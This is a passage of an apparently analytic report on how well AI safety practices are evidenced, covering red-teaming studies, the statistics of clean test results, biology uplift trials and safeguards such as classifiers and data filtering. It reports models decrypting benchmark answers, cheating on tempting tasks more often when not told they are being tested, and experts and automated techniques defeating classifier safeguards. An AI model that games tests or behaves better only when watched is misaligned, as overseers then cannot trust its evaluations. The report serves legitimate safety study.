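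In the United States, companies are helping to write the norms. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September 2026 for shared measurements and incident reporting. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary joint commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

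### What evidence reaches American regulators

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. Agencies also ask for comments before deciding whether to act. Anyone with evidence about a safety practice can submit it in these comments.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to some response from the agency. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing attachments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and other unusable files. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government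 material and websites.

Businesses were the largest group of commenters, and only private individuals cited fewer sources. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own research more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations of several kinds, with 38 of the 779 commenters accounting for 55% of it. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers that had not been peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. Across all commenters, preprints made up 41.9% of the research cited. That is normal for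 computer science, where researchers often post papers months before a journal or conference accepts them, but regulators then have to judge the papers' quality themselves.

Business comments cite little research, even though AI companies know more about their models than anyone else. But the citation count leaves out unpublished tests that a company describes without a reference, and the business category includes many firms that don't build AI models. The study also counts both controlled tests of safeguards and philosophical essays as "research articles", so it can't show how much of the cited research tested a safety practice. It also can't show whether the citations changed any decisions, since many of the proposals have not yet become rules.

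### Grades for companies

AI safety already has letter grades, but they are given to companies. The best known are in the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading developers on their safety practices. Customers and investors can use these grades to see whether one company does more than another, but the grades rest on the assumption that the practices they reward are worth having. A similar scorecard for hospitals in 1988 would probably have given the best grades to those that most diligently used drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and those drugs later proved deadly.

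Audits have the same limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, and cites research on financial auditing. A financial auditor checks whether a firm's accounts follow the accounting rules, but doesn't judge the rules themselves. Similarly, an AI auditor could confirm that a company red-teamed its model for six weeks as promised, but could determine whether six weeks prevents more harm than two only if somebody had studied the question.

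The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, comes closer to a review of the science. But it does not endorse specific policies, so it has no recommendations to grade. The network and the Frontier Model Forum do make recommendations, but neither rates the evidence behind them.

### When experts are the best source available

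There is a good case for relying on experts for now. Someone has to decide how to release next month's model before strong evidence is available, as guideline writers had to do with COVID-19 in early 2020. Experts can also reason well about cases that nobody should test. A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights, so it makes sense to guard them closely without waiting for a trial that leaves some companies' weights unprotected.

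Experts may also know things they cannot publish. The Frontier Model Forum warns that publishing the full details of a test can spread dangerous information and help a developer game the test. If a biologist has watched a model correct a novice's mistakes in making a toxin, the public may see only the biologist's conclusion. Some expert opinion in AI safety therefore probably summarises real but confidential evidence.

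Company staff may have agreed with Schuett and colleagues' statements more than academics did because they had seen the practices work, or because people tend to approve of what their employer already does. The survey did not collect reasons, so it cannot separate these explanations. With only 25 company respondents and 13 academics, the gap itself is also uncertain.

There are better ways to ask experts, such as a Delphi study, in which they answer the same questions more than once and see one another's reasoning in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one. In September 2025, the researchers collected ratings of AI risks, with optional written reasons. In October, they showed the participants, 272 experts in all, the distribution of ratings and the reasons others had given, without names, and let them change their answers. For some questions, they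 defined consensus as more than 60% of responses matching the median rating and at least 90% falling within one point of it.

That study was about risks, but the method would work for safeguards too. A panel could ask experienced red-teamers what problems they had found that routine tests missed, how often this happened, and whether the developer fixed them. Their answers would still be weak evidence, like the surgeon's report on 100 patients, but other people could inspect them.

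## What can red teaming and safety tests show?

Red teaming can find failures for a developer to fix, and it can supply evidence that a model is safe. A red team that is good at finding failures doesn't necessarily provide good evidence of safety, because when it finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have looked in the wrong places.

### What a red team's experience can establish

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from their work on Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. In one of the five cases they describe, the team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component that could have let an outsider reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. In another,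 the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex. They generated 50 images for each description and labelled the sexes by hand to look for stereotypes.

Doctors would call this a case series, which GRADE nearly always rates very low because it has no comparison group. But as with the bowel perforations after colonoscopy, Microsoft's team didn't need a comparison group to show that the video application had a security hole, because anyone with access could check. A case series can therefore be excellent evidence that a particular failure exists.

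Harmful answers are harder to establish than security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who gets one bad answer still doesn't know how often the same prompt would produce another, or why it produced this one. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

Several of the eight lessons are comparisons, and the evidence for these is much weaker. The team reports that simple attacks often work as well as elaborate ones, and that automation helps it cover more risks. Both seem plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how often each kind of attack succeeded, or how many flaws the team found before and after it automated its work. The series also doesn't show that red teaming made the products safer. It includes no similar products that weren't red teamed, and the team only identifies risks, leaving the fixes to the people who build each product.

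Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of test prompts. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models, but it can only measure kinds of harm that its makers thought of. Red-teamers can discover new kinds, though their findings depend partly on what they were asked to look for.

### How instructions change what a red team finds

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some told attackers to elicit any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. They ranged in length from one line to more than 500 words, and the exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same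 type of harm could have instructions with almost nothing in common.

To find out whether this matters, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest version might cover "physical harm", the next only loss of life, and the most specific only one way of causing it.

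This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks under each set and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyse. The attacker, its method and its settings stayed the same throughout. Another language model scored each response for harmfulness on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a successful attack.

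| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, most specific 17.3% | Researchers set the level |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observed afterwards |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observed afterwards |
| Definition of the harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observed afterwards |

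The evidence on detail is controlled, because the researchers changed the level of detail while keeping the source instructions and the type of harm the same. The effect was small and depended on the type of harm. More detail lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as detail increased. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. On the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and the two more detailed versions succeeded about 5% of the time.

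The gap between instructions with and without examples is bigger but is weaker evidence. Whether a set of instructions included examples depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from. Those originals differed in many other ways, and one of those differences may have caused the gap. The evidence on definitions of harm has the same problem.

The statistical tests may also overstate how certain the results are. Attacks written under the same set of instructions share its wording, so 500 of them are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about that wording. The analysis accounts for differences between the original documents, types of harm and target models, but not between the 45 sets of instructions.

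The researchers repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target. It was a stronger attacker and a harder target than the other models, but the same patterns appeared. Nobody has yet shown that these patterns hold for human red-teamers, who may misread the instructions, ask the organiser what they mean, or work harder for prize money. The experiment captured none of this behaviour, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies with human participants. The researchers also relied on a single AI judge, which counted all answers that passed the threshold equally, whether they were mildly harmful or very dangerous.

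Even so, the experiment is good evidence that instructions affect the results of automated red teaming. If a team finds few failures of a certain kind, its instructions may be part of the reason. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions with the results or, if publishing the text would be dangerous, to describe them using the thirteen dimensions.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

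In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues used measurement theory to ask when attack success rates can validly be used to compare systems. According to Kaur, they concluded that the necessary conditions are rarely met.

Comparisons of red-teaming results can mislead when the instructions differ between tests. In the red-teaming experiment, the attack success rate for the same five models was 21.7% under instructions with examples and 14.4% under instructions without them. A developer who used the first kind last year and the second kind this year could report that the success rate had fallen by a third without having changed the model.

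Reported harm rates also depend on whether testers count prompts or responses. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023, it used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Kaur notes that users receive responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If every response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of prompts will produce at least one harmful response in five tries, so two honest testers could report 1% and 4.9% for the same model.

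OpenAI's published guidance advises outside evaluators to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed in a controlled comparison of two systems, and to report them along with the tools each system could use. This makes the comparison fair, but the score still has to measure something worth comparing. Many developers don't publish enough detail for a reader to check even the basics. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

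### What is a test with no failures worth?

Suppose a developer runs 520 harmful prompts through a model, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and gets no harmful responses. The developer might cite this result in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. How much should the result change anyone's view of the model's safety?

Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses. On the riskier one, the model gives a harmful response to a share *p* of prompts. On the safer one, it does so for a smaller share *s*, which Kaur sets at half of *p*. The chance of getting through one prompt without a failure is 1 − *p* on the riskier hypothesis and 1 − *s* on the safer one. For *n* independent prompts, each chance is multiplied by itself *n* times. Dividing one result by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

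likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it provides no evidence. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the safer hypothesis. The odds one should give the riskier hypothesis after the test are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, first for a fairly common harm and then for a rarer one.

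| 520 independent prompts | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier hypothesis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safer hypothesis | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance of no failures if riskier | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Chance of no failures if safer | 7.4% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio for no failures | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Chance of exactly one failure if riskier | 2.8% | 30.9% |
| Chance of exactly one failure if safer | 19.3% | 20.1% |
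| Likelihood ratio for one failure | 0.15 | 1.54 |

For the common harm, a clean result is strong evidence against the riskier hypothesis. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should give the riskier one a probability of about 7% after seeing it. For the rare harm, the same result only lowers that probability from 50% to about 44%, because the riskier model would have passed the test most of the time anyway.

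The formula can also be turned round to show how many prompts a test needs. If a clean result has to bring the likelihood ratio down to some target *t*, the test needs at least this many prompts:

*n* = ln(*t*) / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)], which is roughly ln(1/*t*) / (*p* − *s*)

To cut the odds tenfold (*t* = 0.1), the test needs 458 prompts for the common harm and 4,602 for the rare one. The number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so a tenfold cut would take more than 460,000 prompts for a harm that occurs once in 100,000.

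The required cut in the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. By Kaur's reasoning, the clean result must then cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the failure rate is 1 in 100, which is feasible, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

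Developers can still report a useful upper limit on the failure rate when their test is too small for this. If they see no failures in 520 independent prompts, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 174. This is much more informative than "we observed no harmful outputs", and developers can calculate it from the same results.

A skilled red team may provide more evidence with less testing than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur uses invented figures to illustrate this, with a team that would break nine out of ten unsafe models but only one out of ten safe ones. If that team fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need around 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. But if the team could also break 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the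 odds by only a third. To interpret a failed attack, a reader needs to know how often the same team breaks models known to be unsafe and how often it breaks acceptable ones. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build the unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

### When one failure favours the safer hypothesis

As the bottom row of the table shows, a result that includes a failure can, surprisingly, support the safer hypothesis. For the common harm, a single failure in 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, which raises the odds of the safer hypothesis over the riskier one almost sevenfold.

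This is because both hypotheses predict some failures. In 520 prompts, a rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five failures on average, and a rate of 1 in 200 between two and three. One failure is fewer than either, but closer to what the safer hypothesis predicts. For the rare harm, the riskier hypothesis predicts half a failure on average and the safer one a quarter, so a single failure is evidence for the riskier one. With 520 prompts, the switch happens when the riskier rate is about 1 in 375, where one failure favours neither hypothesis.

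This comparison applies only to these two rates and is easy to misuse. If the developer had claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the single failure would count against that claim, because it is about four times as likely at a rate of 1 in 200. A favourable ratio also doesn't make the failure acceptable. A model that produces working instructions for a weapon even once is capable of doing so, however many harmless responses it gives to other prompts.

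### When prompts are not independent

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Real benchmarks often break this assumption because many of their prompts are rewordings of a smaller number of originals, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is how strongly results within a family resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 25 prompts per family and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. For the common harm, a clean result would then cut the odds by a factor of roughly two instead of fourteen. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similar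 prompts always make a clean result less informative.

Human red teaming violates the independence assumption even more clearly. If an expert tries 100 attacks, adapting each to the response to the last, the whole campaign should count as one trial. A second trial requires starting from scratch, ideally with a different expert.

### From the test to real use

A test can also be large and well counted but measure the wrong things, in which case GRADE would call its evidence indirect. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. If a model can spot errors that somebody has inserted into a published laboratory protocol, that doesn't show it could help a user work out why a real experiment failed, which is closer to what worries people about biological weapons.

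Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, by two measures of textual similarity. This difference is partly deliberate, since the prompts are meant to mimic attacks and most users are not attackers. Nobody knows whether the prompts resemble real attacks, because nobody has published a large collection of real attacks.

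Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which that model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web and decrypted the answers. This inflates the score on a test of ability, while the concern with safety tests is that a model will behave better than it would in real use.

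A small experiment suggests that this can happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The slightly older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

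This is controlled evidence, since only the one line differed. But it covers only one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the changes in an earlier post. Peralice also calls the work very tentative. Another of peralice's observations supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of such tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system and that nobody had built as a trap.

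Anthropic's measurements don't show how much evaluation awareness affects its safety test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

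Kaur's formula shows how much a model's recognition of tests could weaken the evidence. Suppose that, in the clean result for the common harm, the model recognised nine in ten of the prompts as tests and would have answered those harmlessly on either hypothesis. Only the other 52 prompts would then provide any evidence, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.073 to 0.77. If the model recognised every prompt, the ratio would be 1 however many prompts the developer added.

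The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, raised the same worry without mathematics after reading Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. If the model had been deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things? nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said very little of that doubt came from evidence in the report.

### What Anthropic advises testers to do

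Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. By Kaur's calculation, that claim is hard to support. If the older model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and the new one on 1 in 200, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

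Anthropic says a safety test should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This is the right target, but a score based on responses is only a surrogate for it. Measuring the effect on people requires a different kind of study, such as an uplift trial.

The company says its recommendations are based on its own experiences, so they count as expert opinion here. It does cite published research for one of its premises, that AI tests are easy to game. The experiment on red-teaming instructions gives related support, because it showed that changing the wording can shift a score while the model stays the same.

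Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a separate guide that also draws on the company's experience, contains advice that applies to most safety tests. It recommends counting both harmful answers and over-refusals, checking automated graders against human experts and reporting how often they agree, and not letting a model grade itself or related models. The guide includes no experiment showing how much this advice improves a test. Some of this advice hardly needs one, because a test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

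The guide also suggests a rough minimum of 100 different items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simple questions. We can use Kaur's formula to check this advice. If 1,000 independent questions produce no failures, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 150. The odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only 40%. If 100 conversations produce no failures, the odds that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 also fall by only about 40%. A developer who stops at the suggested minimum for complex conversations will therefore learn fairly little about a failure that happens once in every hundred.

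## What evidence supports refusing dangerous requests?

Refusing to help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon prevents harm only if three claims hold: the AI model would help a novice more than a search engine would, the safeguard stops the model from giving that help, and the person can't get the same help elsewhere. The burden on biologists and chemists with legitimate questions must also be tolerable. (Conversations about self-harm need different evidence, because the person at risk is the one asking.) Researchers have run controlled experiments on the first two claims and measured some of the burden on legitimate users, but they know very little about what happens to people after a model refuses to help them.

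### Does AI make novices more capable?

Two early uplift trials, both published in 2024, found little sign that AI helps people with dangerous tasks. OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy, small enough to be due to chance. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 times in 100. With so few teams, though, RAND could easily have missed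 a real effect.

By early 2025 these results looked dated. A researcher recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researcher and a group called Active Site wanted to know whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the resulting trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. The AI models ran without safety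 classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected far more successes, so the trial had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

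Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

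AI gives novices a much larger benefit on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three. However, only ten people did the written questions, switching between AI and the internet alone. The AI models often scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help, so part of the gain may come from people passing on a model's answer.

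Both trials used models from around the first half of 2025, so the gap between their results probably comes from the difference in tasks. A model can answer written questions almost unaided, but a person has to do laboratory work. Making a biological weapon requires that work, so the smaller estimate is more relevant.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a search engine, some had an unnamed pre-release AI model, and some planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts rated the plans without knowing which involved the model. To count as "material" uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both in plans people wrote with the model and in plans they revised with it.

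Only the radiological plans passed. The test was demanding, so failing it doesn't mean the model gave no help. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. In the chemical plans, the model also came close to the threshold for improving the practical, non-scientific side of an existing plan.

The newest trial appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Ten people planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from Beam, a model about to launch, and ten did so with Kimi K3, an existing rival. The two groups' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without an AI model. The two groups' results would also have been similar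 if both models had helped enormously.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result with AI | Age of models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Internet only | Accuracy on tasks about creating a biological threat | Mild gain, not significant | About 10 months |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | Viability of attack plans | No significant difference | About half a year or more |
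| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Internet only | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% | Mostly 6 to 10 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Internet only | Written and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | Mostly 9 to 12 months |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people | Search engine | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Material gain for radiological plans only | Unknown (unnamed, tested before release) |
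| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people | Another AI model | Plan for reconstructing a virus | No significant difference | New |

The only large laboratory trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. AI has also begun to do some of the work itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI agents that outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory equipment. A trial of how well a model advises a novice may understate the danger from a model that can do part of the work.

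### What developers disclose about their own tests

Developers rely mostly on their own tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and they describe those tests in a report published with the model. For example, Anthropic's internal trials of Claude Opus 4 found that the model gave notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that this finding contributed to the company's decision to put the model in a stricter safety category.

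Outsiders can judge such a decision only if they know how the developer ran the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They cite CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent. STREAM is a checklist in six parts:

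- what threat the test relates to, and which results would raise or settle the concern
- how many questions the test has, and how people or software scored the answers
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how testers drew out its full abilities
- how well the model did, and how uncertain that result is
- how well human experts, or some other suitable comparison, did on the same test
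- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

Under STREAM, a developer can leave dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed then available, and all three predate the checklist. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what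 result would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an earlier model, o1. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report mentioned the format, but readers had no way of knowing that the easier format might be hiding an improvement.

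Gemini's report compared the model with its predecessors but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model outperformed human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

Uplift trials bear most directly on the case for refusals, but they have the least developed reporting standard. The first version of STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on them, and Reed and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

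### Do safeguards reduce harmful answers?

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, train the model to decline dangerous requests, or add classifiers that monitor conversations and cut off dangerous ones.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison with and without a safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers*. At Anthropic, they trained classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They then ran automated attempts to trick Claude into giving chemical weapons information, including kinds of attempt not included in the classifiers' training data. Claude refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them.

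The researchers also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But this prototype refused requests much more often than the later version. The best evidence from human attackers therefore came from a different system than the evidence of a low refusal rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer design. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and in 1,700 hours no attacker got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The attackers' failure carries some weight because similar teams had broken two earlier designs.

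Comparisons between the designs are less certain than they look. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the oldest design and two in 226,000 attempts against its successor, about half the failure rate. But if both designs were equally strong, chance alone would give the successor two or fewer of those 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different models.

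Classifiers clearly make it harder to get dangerous answers, but a determined and skilled attacker may still defeat any of these systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the reward programme defeated one of the intermediate designs, though it took substantial effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best defended systems.

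A different line of work asks whether a model should refuse outright or give a safe part of the answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training makes a model judge the request when it should judge its own answer. A student and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and a general explanation may be harmless to give to both. The OpenAI team therefore gave each practice answer a score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and rewarded the model with the product of the two:

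reward = helpfulness × safety

A response that gives detailed instructions for making a toxin scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. A general explanation, or a refusal that points the user to a legitimate alternative, can score well on both safety and helpfulness.

To test the method, the team trained two versions of one model that differed only in this part of their training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the version trained on partial answers was roughly half a point more helpful on a four-point scale than the version trained on refusals. Human reviewers also compared the versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which was which. They rated 90% of the partial-answer version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal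 version, and found a third fewer clearly unsafe responses from the partial-answer version. They judged the partial-answer version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version in 30%.

This is good evidence that partial answers are better than flat refusals for requests of this kind. However, automated grading found the new version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The experiment also had no version without safety training, so it can't show how much harm either method prevents. OpenAI's released models show a larger change. Among unsafe answers to the biological prompts, 42.7% of those from o3, which had refusal training, had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5, which learned to give partial answers. But the two models differ in many other ways.

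Neither kind of training does much to protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can alter it and run it without classifiers. Filtering the training data might last longer, since the model never learns the dangerous material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and left its useful abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered language models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to teach them the missing material.

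The most thorough test so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from AISI and academia. They studied models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text, training them from scratch in five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. When viral proteins were filtered out, increasing model size produced only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and the models lost almost nothing on some others.

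Further training undid the filter, restoring the lost performance for about $80 of computing time even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the language-model filtering described in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100, so 10,000 steps of training is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Neither figure includes the work of finding suitable data, and some people would lack the skill to use it.

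Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reported that some biological models could quickly recover filtered knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries more than it blocks them, and warns that language models may help people remove such safeguards.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

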